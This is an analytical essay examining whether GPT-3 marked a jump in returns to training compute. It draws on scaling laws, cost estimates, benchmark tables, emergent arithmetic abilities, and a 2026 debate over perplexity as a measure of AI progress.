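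Comparing only runs on Nvidia chips, which avoids the uncertain prices of Google's TPUs, also suggests that GPT-3's cost was not very unusual. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the most expensive of these runs before GPT-3 was Google's translation system of September 2016, at about $300,000. More than three and a half years later, GPT-3 raised the record to $1.1 million. If the record had grown 2.4-fold a year, it would have risen more than twentyfold in that time. The translation system also cost over a thousand times the average trend for all systems at its date, compared with a little over a hundred times for GPT-3.

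### OPT-175B and the fall in price

In May 2022, Meta published OPT-175B, a language model it had built to replicate GPT-3. Meta's training log records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The 2022 estimate that put GPT-3's final run at $12 million puts OPT-175B at $1.7 million, so by that comparison the price fell sevenfold in two years.

The real fall was probably smaller, because the $12 million is doubtful. Cottier and colleagues estimate a rental price of $1.5 million for OPT-175B, about a third of the AI Index's rental estimate of $4.3 million for GPT-3. Their estimate of wear and electricity is $0.7 million, also about a third of GPT-3's $2 million. The OPT-175B figures leave out Meta's experiments and failed attempts, which the model's developers say brought the total to roughly twice the cost of the main run.

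Better chips explain much of the fall. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which has two and a half times the peak speed of the V100 and cost about 30 percent more when new. Developers had also learned to keep large clusters busier. BLOOM, another 2022 model of about GPT-3's size, ran its A100s at 48 percent of their peak speed, while GPT-3's V100s seem to have run at about 20 percent. At rental prices, OpenAI paid roughly $3 million more to have such a model two years earlier.

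## Whether the relation between compute and loss changed

We can tell whether returns jumped by comparing GPT-3's loss with an earlier measured curve of loss against compute. OpenAI published such a curve in January 2020, four months before it announced GPT-3.

### The curve before GPT-3

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from WebText2, the expanded version of GPT-2's training data. They measured each model's loss on similar text kept out of training. Their parameter counts exclude the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the results then followed a much cleaner curve.

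The loss depended strongly on scale and only weakly on the network's shape. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. Kaplan and colleagues fitted three power laws, one for each resource that can hold a model back:

- too few parameters: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076
- too little text: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095
- too little compute: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

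N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). The third formula matters most here. It assumes that the developer chooses the best model size for each amount of compute.

The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

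The largest models in the study were the same size as GPT-2. Training one for the standard 250,000 steps, at about 524,000 tokens a step, would have taken about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 took roughly 270 times as much, so it tested the law far outside the range in which OpenAI had measured it.

### GPT-3's position on the curve

Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for 14 models: the eight sizes of GPT-3 and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. Each model has its own curve, which falls as training goes on and then levels off, because a small network can only learn so much. The lower edge of the curves shows the lowest loss any of the models reached for each amount of compute.

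The lower edge of the loss curves followed the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute. Brown and colleagues report "only small deviations from the predicted curve".

Kaplan's formula gives the size of the expected improvement. GPT-3's training compute was about 3,630 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.76. The smaller version called GPT-3 XL, with 1.3 billion parameters, used 1/132 of that compute, for which the formula gives 2.25. So 132 times the compute should lower the loss by 22 percent, or a little over a fifth. (The exact losses depend on the text and on how a program splits it into tokens, so the percentage is more reliable than either number.)

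A large jump in returns would have been easy to see on this chart. If the exponent had doubled to 0.10 just above the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, GPT-3's loss would have been about 24 percent below the line.

The chart can't rule out a small change in returns. The curve is so flat that lowering the loss by 2 percent takes about 1.5 times the compute, so a loss just 2 percent below the line would mean that GPT-3's training was about 1.5 times as effective as expected. But a gain of that size would be minor next to the increase in compute.

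GPT-3 was not an independent test of the scaling law, since all ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper also worked on GPT-3. But they had published the exponent relating loss to compute before GPT-3's results came out.

### Separating the recipe from the scale

We can use GPT-3 XL to distinguish a better training recipe from a steeper curve of loss against compute. OpenAI trained this small model with GPT-3's recipe, including its training text, context length and attention pattern. XL is slightly smaller than GPT-2 and took about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, close to the central estimate of 1.9 × 10²¹ for GPT-2. The difference between GPT-2 and XL therefore mostly reflects the recipe, and the difference between XL and the full GPT-3 reflects scale.

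OpenAI tested all three models on several of the same tasks without solved examples in the prompt. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. In Natural Questions, it answers factual questions from memory. In CoQA, it answers questions about a passage and is scored on how much its wording overlaps with human answers. The GPT-2 scores come from Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, and from Brown and colleagues' summary of that work.

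| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 XL | GPT-3 | Gain from recipe | Gain from scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (percent correct) | 63.2 | 63.6 | 76.2 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Natural Questions (percent correct) | 4 | 4.4 | 14.6 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| CoQA (overlap score out of 100) | 55 | 65.3 | 81.5 | 10 | 16 |

Scale accounts for nearly all of the gain on the first two tests and about 60 percent on CoQA.

The LAMBADA split is uncertain because GPT-2 and GPT-3 may have been tested differently. GPT-2 often predicted a word that could continue the passage but could not end it, so Radford and colleagues added a filter that blocked common words of that kind. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 52.7 percent. If OpenAI tested GPT-3 without one, 52.7 is the fairer baseline, and the recipe accounts for 11 points, nearly half of the total gain. Differences in prompt wording or in how answers were chosen could also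 have affected the other two tests.

XL is also a slightly weak baseline. Every size of GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the full model used more compute than XL only because it has more parameters. By Kaplan's law, a developer with XL's budget would have done better to train a somewhat larger model on less text. The parameter formula implies that a model of XL's size can't get its loss below about 2.33 however long it trains, whereas the compute formula gives 2.25 for XL's budget. The expected fall in loss from XL to the full model is therefore closer to 24 percent than 22.

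The sizes between XL and the full GPT-3 help show whether the curve became steeper near the top. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 7.8 percent, which is 1.8 times the score of XL, a model a tenth its size. The full GPT-3 has thirteen times as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter version and scored 1.9 times as high. The last step added twice as many points as the one before, but the proportional gains were about equal, so returns didn't change.

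### Penn Treebank

On the Penn Treebank, an older text collection that OpenAI used to test both models, the loss fell from 3.58 for GPT-2 to 3.02 for GPT-3, a drop of 0.56, or 16 percent.

This is less than the 22 percent or so that the compute law predicts, but the law applies to text like the training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on other kinds of text is higher by a roughly constant amount. If so, we should compare absolute falls in loss instead of percentages. For a model with 165 times GPT-2's compute, the law predicts a fall of 0.51. With the lowest and highest plausible estimates of GPT-2's compute, it predicts 0.63 and 0.41. The actual fall of 0.56 is within this range. The comparison is approximate because perplexity on the Penn Treebank is an average per word, and some words consist of several tokens.

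The four sizes of GPT-2 allow a second check. Radford and colleagues trained them all on the same text and tested each on the Penn Treebank. The table gives the loss for each size, converted from perplexity, and the improvement in loss per doubling of the parameter count.

| Step | Growth in parameters | Fall in loss | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million to 345 million | 2.9-fold | 0.33 | 0.21 |
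| 345 million to 762 million | 2.2-fold | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 762 million to 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 2.0-fold | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 113-fold | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Each doubling of compute reduced the loss by less than the one before, and the step to GPT-3 continued the pattern. Some shrinkage is normal for a power law, because a constant percentage of a smaller loss is a smaller amount. A jump in returns would have made the last figure larger than 0.12. GPT-3 was trained on a wider range of text than GPT-2, which may have affected this result in either direction, but the change in text would have had to cancel out a jump almost exactly to hide it.

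### The forecast of diminishing returns

Some researchers expected further scaling to achieve little. In April 2020, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that a system can't learn the full meaning of language from text alone and also needs perception, action and social contact. Part of their evidence came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage when people need at least 50 tokens of context to do so. Microsoft's Turing-NLG had twice as many parameters as Nvidia's Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5 points higher, at 68.0 percent. Bisk and colleagues concluded in the original version, as quoted by Brown and colleagues, that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

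GPT-3 then scored 76.2 percent without examples in the prompt and 86.4 percent with them. In a revised version, Bisk and colleagues called the eight-point gain impressive but noted that about a quarter of the test remained unsolved. They still expected each further increase in scale to improve results less.

The record scores alone suggest the opposite. From GPT-2 to Turing-NLG, parameters grew 11-fold and the score rose by 5 points. From Turing-NLG to GPT-3, parameters grew tenfold and the score rose by 8. Someone plotting only these models might conclude that returns had jumped. The smaller versions of GPT-3 lead to a different conclusion:

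| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | LAMBADA, no examples (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (with filter) | 1.5 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 63.2 |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 63.6 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 67.1 |
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 66.5 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 70.3 |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 68.0 |
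| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 72.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 76.2 |

The version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters beat Turing-NLG with two-fifths of the parameters and about three-quarters of the compute. Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG were apparently somewhat weak for their size, at least on this test, which made scaling look less productive than it was. (The developers may not have run the test in the same way, so a gap of two points shouldn't carry much weight.)

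Within the GPT-3 family, the results support Bisk and colleagues' revised claim. A tenfold increase in parameters, from GPT-3 XL to the 13-billion-parameter model, added 9 points, and a further thirteenfold increase added fewer than 4.

Part of that slowdown comes from the test, because a prompt without examples doesn't show that the answer has to be the last word of the sentence. When the prompt included examples, the last step cut the share of wrong answers from 18.7 to 13.6 percent, a reduction of about a quarter, compared with about an eighth without examples. Brown and colleagues also found that a significant minority of the LAMBADA passages appeared in GPT-3's training text, though their analysis suggests that this made a negligible difference.

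GPT-3 surprised people who had expected returns to fall, but that doesn't mean returns rose. Three possible exponents for the stretch between XL's compute and GPT-3's show the difference. All three cases start from a loss of 2.25:

| What happens to the curve | Exponent | Loss at GPT-3's compute | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It flattens, as sceptics expected | 0.025 | 1.99 | 11 percent |
| It continues | 0.050 | 1.76 | 22 percent |
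| Returns jump | 0.100 | 1.38 | 39 percent |

A forecaster who expected the first row and observed the second would find that loss had fallen twice as much as predicted, even though the relation between compute and loss had not changed. The evidence from OpenAI's chart and from the Penn Treebank fits the second row.

### The better returns that OpenAI missed

In 2020, developers could have reached a lower loss with the same compute, but nobody had found out how. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on making models larger. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as many tokens. They reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so it is more efficient to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levels off.

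Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so that with ten times the compute, each should be 3.2 times as large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

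Chinchilla also beat GPT-3, but with more training compute. DeepMind trained it on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, which implies about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice GPT-3's total. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute would have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that following the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four for large models. If that applies to GPT-3, OpenAI could have matched its loss for $1.2 million to $2.3 million in compute rental instead of $4.6 million, or spent the same amount and lowered the loss by only a further 3 to 7 percent.

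According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule to three choices: the models were small, the parameter counts left out embeddings, and every run had a warm-up of the same length. (The warm-up is the start of training, when the program gradually increases the size of its changes to the parameters.) Leaving out the embeddings gave Kaplan and colleagues their clean curve, but it also helped distort their rule. At the sizes they tested, their rule is about as efficient as Chinchilla's and falls behind only at larger scales, so small models could not reveal the error.

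The smooth line on OpenAI's chart shows the loss reached with OpenAI's way of dividing compute between model size and training data. A different division could have reached slightly lower loss with the same compute. GPT-3 therefore got less from its compute than it could have, which makes a jump in returns at GPT-3 less plausible. The gain from rebalancing came in 2022, as an improvement in methods.

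### How much progress came from scale

Methods normally improve every year, and some of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 presumably came from that. Ho and colleagues, a team led by Epoch AI, estimated the normal rate of improvement from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 that had results on the Penn Treebank or on collections of Wikipedia text. They fitted a scaling law in which better methods have the same effect as adding parameters and tokens, and this effect grows at a steady rate each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

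By this estimate, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over the whole period. Gundlach and colleagues report that compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for 62 percent of the combined gain. They also cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that the estimate for methods may be ten times too high because models with better methods also tended to have more compute. With that correction, compute's share rises to 68 percent.

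At the same rate, better methods would have made each unit of compute 3.8 times as effective over the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, with an interval of 2 to 8.5 times. Compute itself grew about 165-fold, so scale would account for about 80 percent of the gain, with a range of 70 to 87 percent.

Scale may account for a larger share of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because OpenAI changed little else. Most of the recipe change was in the training text, and in one large comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, most older web collections differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. Compared with GPT-2's scores, GPT-3 XL's scores on Natural Questions and LAMBADA (using GPT-2's filtered score) suggest hardly any gain from the recipe, though its CoQA score suggests a larger one.

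Ho and colleagues' method can't show whether returns jumped in a particular year, because it assumes that methods improve at a constant rate. They tried versions in which the exponents differ or change over time, and these explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation in results not used to fit them, compared with about 91 percent for their preferred version. It is therefore hard to tell from published results alone whether a method multiplies the effect of all compute equally or makes the curve steeper.

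Experiments can distinguish a jump in training investment from a jump in returns. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale.

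Most other changes had no such effect. The researchers took a modern transformer and undid four improvements made since 2017, including how it represents token order and the schedule for the size of its training steps, and the exponent hardly changed. OpenAI's changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3 were at least as modest, so this is some evidence that they didn't make the curve steeper either.

Extrapolating to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla rule, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they counted. The first two gains both depend on scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. The extrapolations are long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. A small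 error in the LSTM's exponent would change the totals considerably, and better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) analyzes benchmark scores and divides the progress of more recent models into the effects of scaling, methods that all developers share, methods particular to one company, and differences between individual models. Scaling alone raised the best models' odds of a correct answer about 18-fold, enough to raise a score from 10 to 67 percent. Methods mattered more for efficiency, allowing much smaller models to reach a score of 15 percent. Shared and company-specific methods contributed about equally to that gain. These results concern test scores rather than loss, but they also attribute much of the progress at the frontier to scale.

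If a method helps large models more than small ones, the split between inputs and returns depends on the baseline model. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year while compute grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the 165-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 makes the advantage about six times larger, even without new methods. Someone measuring progress against LSTMs would credit this improvement to methods, while someone measuring it against GPT-2 would credit it to compute.

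GPT-2 is the better comparison for this question because it already used the transformer, the 2017 architecture that made loss fall faster with compute. OpenAI got better results with GPT-3 by training a much larger transformer, which fits a jump in training investment with no change in the relation between compute and loss.

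## Whether useful abilities jumped while the loss fell smoothly

People use language models to translate, answer questions or write code, and these abilities could improve suddenly even while the loss falls smoothly. If that happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's compute produced an unusually large return after all, measured by the abilities people care about.

Useful abilities can jump while the loss falls smoothly because loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. A model that can't add has to guess among ten digits, which gives a loss of 2.3 on those tokens. If the model learns to add and that loss falls to 0.1, its average loss falls by only about 0.00002. The average loss fell by roughly 0.5 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, more than 20,000 times as much, so a model could learn to add without any visible change in a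 chart of its average loss.

### The 2021 exchange

In November 2021 Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, posted a graph of the best Penn Treebank results over time. Barnett estimated that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of ordinary progress, and called this a discontinuity but not a very shocking one. Barnett suggested that OpenAI may have seen a chance to get two years ahead of everyone else by putting a lot of compute into language models.

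That explanation attributes the lead to inputs, and it fits the figures. GPT-3's compute was itself 0.6 to 1.9 years ahead of the trend from GPT-2, which could account for most or all of the lead.

Gwern replied that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with its perplexity. Nobody can tell from a model's perplexity what it can do. Nobody had predicted, for example, whether learning from examples in the prompt would start to work well at one billion parameters or a hundred billion. Gwern thought the curve for total loss was smooth only because it averages hundreds or thousands of abilities, each of which improves in its own burst.

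Gwern had already complained in a 2020 essay on GPT-3 that standard tests largely missed the difference from GPT-2. He argued that no one would predict from GPT-3's scores on Penn Treebank or LAMBADA that it could write jokes and working computer code.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, answered that people usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about, not just perplexity. He agreed that GPT-3 had really surprised people. But he thought the surprise was that the trends had continued when pessimists had expected them to break, and that the graphs for individual tasks supported this as well as the graph for perplexity.

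Barnett replied that the claim was only about whether GPT-3 was predictable, and that perplexity tracks some useful qualities. When Google tested versions of its chatbot Meena, people's ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. Barnett expected few abilities to jump while perplexity changed smoothly, though arithmetic might be an exception. Barnett also found it a little suspicious that the things said to have jumped were so hard to measure.

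Gwern is right that we can't predict from perplexity alone which ability will appear next, but people's surprise at an ability doesn't show that returns changed.

Another participant pointed to revenue, since companies would pay for GPT-3 and hardly anyone would have paid for GPT-2. Barnett answered that every new product goes from no revenue to some. Revenue shows that a model is good enough to sell, but if the previous model was only slightly too weak, a small improvement would be enough.

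In another reply, a commenter suggested that a smooth curve could still produce a shock because developers increase model size in large steps. A new model can then land halfway up the curve for some ability when the previous one was still at the bottom. The commenter thought this had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic.

### A large step along an S-shaped curve

A test score can't go below 0 percent or above 100 percent. If the score for an ability starts near the bottom and ends near the top, its curve is usually shaped like a stretched S, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

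Here is an invented ability that follows such a curve:

odds of a correct answer = (compute ÷ 1,000)²

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so odds of 1 mean a score of 50 percent and odds of 4 mean 80 percent.

| Compute | Odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 percent |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 percent |
| 200 | 0.04 | 4 percent |
| 500 | 0.25 | 20 percent |
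| 1,000 | 1 | 50 percent |
| 2,000 | 4 | 80 percent |
| 5,000 | 25 | 96 percent |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9999 percent |

Suppose a developer trains three models, with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute. The first hundredfold increase adds one point to the score and the second adds 98. The formula is the same throughout, and the ability would improve step by step across models with 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 units. Anyone who sees only the original three models will probably conclude that returns jumped.

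With ordinary growth in compute, the same ability would arrive more slowly. If compute grows fivefold a year from 100 units, the score is 20 percent after one year, 86 percent after two and 99 percent after three. The large step compresses nearly three years of progress into one release, so the jump in compute looks like a jump in returns.

On this S-curve, doubling compute from 100 units adds 3 percentage points, and doubling it from 1,000 adds 30. But each doubling multiplies the odds by four, so returns measured in odds are constant. Odds are therefore a better measure for testing whether a real curve became steeper than an ordinary S-curve.

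### GPT-3's arithmetic scores

Across GPT-3's eight sizes, compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues gave each model 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. These are the percentages of correct answers, as Brown and colleagues report them, when the prompt included 50 solved examples:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Three-digit subtraction | Four-digit addition |
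|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 0.40 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 94.2 | 25.5 |

The 1.3-billion-parameter model, about the size of GPT-2, got 11 of the 2,000 three-digit additions right, while the full GPT-3 got about 1,600. Most of this improvement came between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained no model between those sizes.

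An ordinary S-shaped curve could pass through the last two points. From the 13-billion-parameter model to the full GPT-3, the odds of a correct three-digit addition rose 45-fold, an average of 2.8-fold for each doubling of the model's size. If the odds rose steadily, models with 26, 52 and 104 billion parameters would have scored about 20, 41 and 66 percent. But the data are also consistent with a score that stayed near 10 percent up to 100 billion parameters and then shot up.

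The size of the final step doesn't fully explain the jump, though. Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the model only doubled in size, but its score on two-digit addition rose from 12 to 56 percent, and its odds of getting a three-digit addition right rose tenfold. The previous step, from 2.7 to 6.7 billion parameters, was proportionally larger but raised the three-digit odds by only a fifth. So the curve did become much steeper, starting below the size of the full GPT-3.

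These results come from only one model of each size, so part of the difference could be luck in training. The prompt also matters. With one solved example instead of 50, the 13-billion-parameter model did better at three-digit addition, scoring 15.4 percent, while the full GPT-3 dropped to 65.5 percent. The jump between the two models therefore looks considerably smaller with one example.

Gwern suggests in his essay why a network's arithmetic might improve abruptly. At first, the network can predict sums best by memorising common ones. But the training text contains far too many different sums to memorise, so with enough parameters and data, the network can predict them better by using a general procedure for adding. Once it learns such a procedure, it starts getting many sums right at about the same time.

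Brown and colleagues found some evidence that GPT-3 was calculating. They searched its training text for the three-digit test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers also looked like failures to carry a 1. These findings make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the high scores, but they don't show how suddenly the procedure appeared as the models got larger.

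### Abilities other than arithmetic

Arithmetic is unusual among the abilities OpenAI tested. In another task, the model had to recover a word that had a random punctuation mark or space between its letters. With examples in the prompt, the four largest models scored 7, 11, 27 and 67 percent. The last increase was the largest in percentage points, but scores had already been rising over several model sizes.

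Broader measures show no jump. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the average score with examples in the prompt was 60.0 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 66.9 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 73.2 for the full GPT-3. The first increase in size, tenfold, added 6.9 points, and the second, thirteenfold, added 6.3.

News articles written by the models also became gradually harder to recognise as machine-written as the models grew. About 80 people judged each model's articles, and guessing would have been right half the time. They were right 62 percent of the time with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 55 percent with the 13-billion-parameter model and 52 percent with the full GPT-3. Most of the improvement had come at smaller sizes, though someone who read only GPT-3's articles might have thought this was a new ability.

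Some abilities had hardly begun to appear. For example, no size of GPT-3 could recover a word from its reversed spelling even 1 percent of the time. We would roughly expect this if each ability improves along its own curve and the curves rise at different scales. GPT-3's large increase in scale happened to cover the steep part of several curves, including the one for three-digit arithmetic, but was too small to reach the steep part of others.

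### How the choice of score affects the jump

Counting only exact answers makes progress look more sudden. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets a three-digit answer right with probability *p*³. GPT-3's scores for three-digit addition would then imply a *p* of 11 percent for the smallest model, barely better than guessing, and 21, 44 and 93 percent for the three largest. These figures are only illustrative, because some sums have four digits and errors are unlikely to be independent. Exact scores rose ninefold from the 6.7-billion to the 13-billion-parameter model, while *p* only doubled. But *p* still rose more over that one doubling in size than over the previous fiftyfold increase, so the scoring exaggerates the change but doesn't account for all of it.

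The way abilities were scored explains some of the apparent jumps, but probably not all of them. In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. One of its examples was GPT-3's arithmetic. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and showed that GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when nearly correct answers received partial credit. But in 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University found that performance on some tests stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scores.

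A smoother score isn't always a better measure of usefulness. Someone who needs the sum of two numbers gets little benefit from an answer with two correct digits out of three. Exact scores are therefore appropriate for judging whether GPT-3 suddenly became useful for addition, though partial credit is more informative about whether its underlying skill suddenly improved.

### Small gains that compound over long tasks

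The same multiplication matters more in tasks with many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how long a task a model can complete if it gets each step right with probability *p* and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing *t* steps is *p*ᵗ, so the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

H = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

With *s* set at one half, the formula gives:

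| Accuracy on each step | Gain in accuracy | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | | 6.6 |
| 95 percent | 5 points | 13.5 |
| 97.5 percent | 2.5 points | 27 |
| 98.75 percent | 1.25 points | 55 |

Each gain in accuracy is half as large as the one before, but the length of task the model can complete still doubles every time. Progress would seem to slow down to someone testing single steps and to accelerate to someone who wanted the model to do long jobs, even though accuracy depended on compute in the same way throughout.

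Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models can complete more steps of a task correctly. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models still kept the total correct for many more steps, and the benefit of size didn't appear to shrink. The researchers tested at most four sizes from any one model family, too few to fit a scaling law.

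The formula is too simple because a model's accuracy doesn't stay constant. When Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards. Increasing model size didn't fix this in models that answer without reasoning first. An improvement that prevents early errors could therefore increase the length of tasks a model can complete by more than the formula predicts.

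### Task lengths for GPT-2 and GPT-3

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that this time has doubled about every seven months for leading models.

METR's original estimates, from March 2025, were roughly 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 9 seconds for GPT-3. For GPT-3, METR tested davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, as a stand-in for the 2020 model.

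If task length doubled every seven months, it should have grown 4.6-fold in the slightly more than 15 months between the two models, from 2 seconds to about 9. GPT-3 was therefore on the trend. Because of rounding, GPT-2's figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, but this moves GPT-3's position relative to the trend by less than three months in either direction.

This is weak evidence that GPT-3 was on trend, since METR fitted the trend to data that included both models. The stand-in may also have been better than the original GPT-3, and performance on tasks that take a person a few seconds is a poor measure of the ability to do useful work.

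Comparing task length with compute makes a jump in returns look even less likely. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, compute grew about 165-fold and task length 4.5-fold, for an elasticity of about 0.3. Since then, training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while a seven-month doubling time makes task length grow 3.3-fold a year, for an elasticity of about 0.7. Each percentage increase in compute was thus accompanied by a smaller increase in task length at GPT-3 than later on. (Better training methods produced part of the later growth, so 0.7 is not the return to compute alone.)

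### The 2026 dispute over perplexity

The disagreement between Barnett and Gwern returned in a new form in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure of AI progress. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods for improving AI systems only make use of the intelligence gained by learning to predict a huge body of data. On this view, better prediction should be a good guide to AI progress, and developers could use it to set common safety standards.

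OpenAI had kept such measurements private since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onward, OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which it kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

| Model or range | Loss on OpenAI's code | What OpenAI reports or expects |
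|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| A later model | 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative abilities |

(These losses can't be compared with GPT-3's, because the text is different and code is easier to predict than ordinary prose.)

The last row is closer to what Gwern asked for in 2021, a forecast that connects a level of loss with new abilities. But it doesn't include any particular ability, and OpenAI learned what a model with a loss of 0.76 could do only after training one. That model did new mathematics, while people used GPT-4 for everyday work, and no one could have predicted this difference from the 0.15 decrease in loss alone.

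OpenAI's leaders soon connected the measure to policy. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree to limit how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each further step. Such a limit requires a way to measure capability, so it matters whether models with the same loss have the same abilities.

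Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, replied for the company on 4 December. According to The Rupture Brief, he objected that each company measures loss on its own code, so their figures aren't comparable. He also gave an example of two models with about the same loss but a large difference in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

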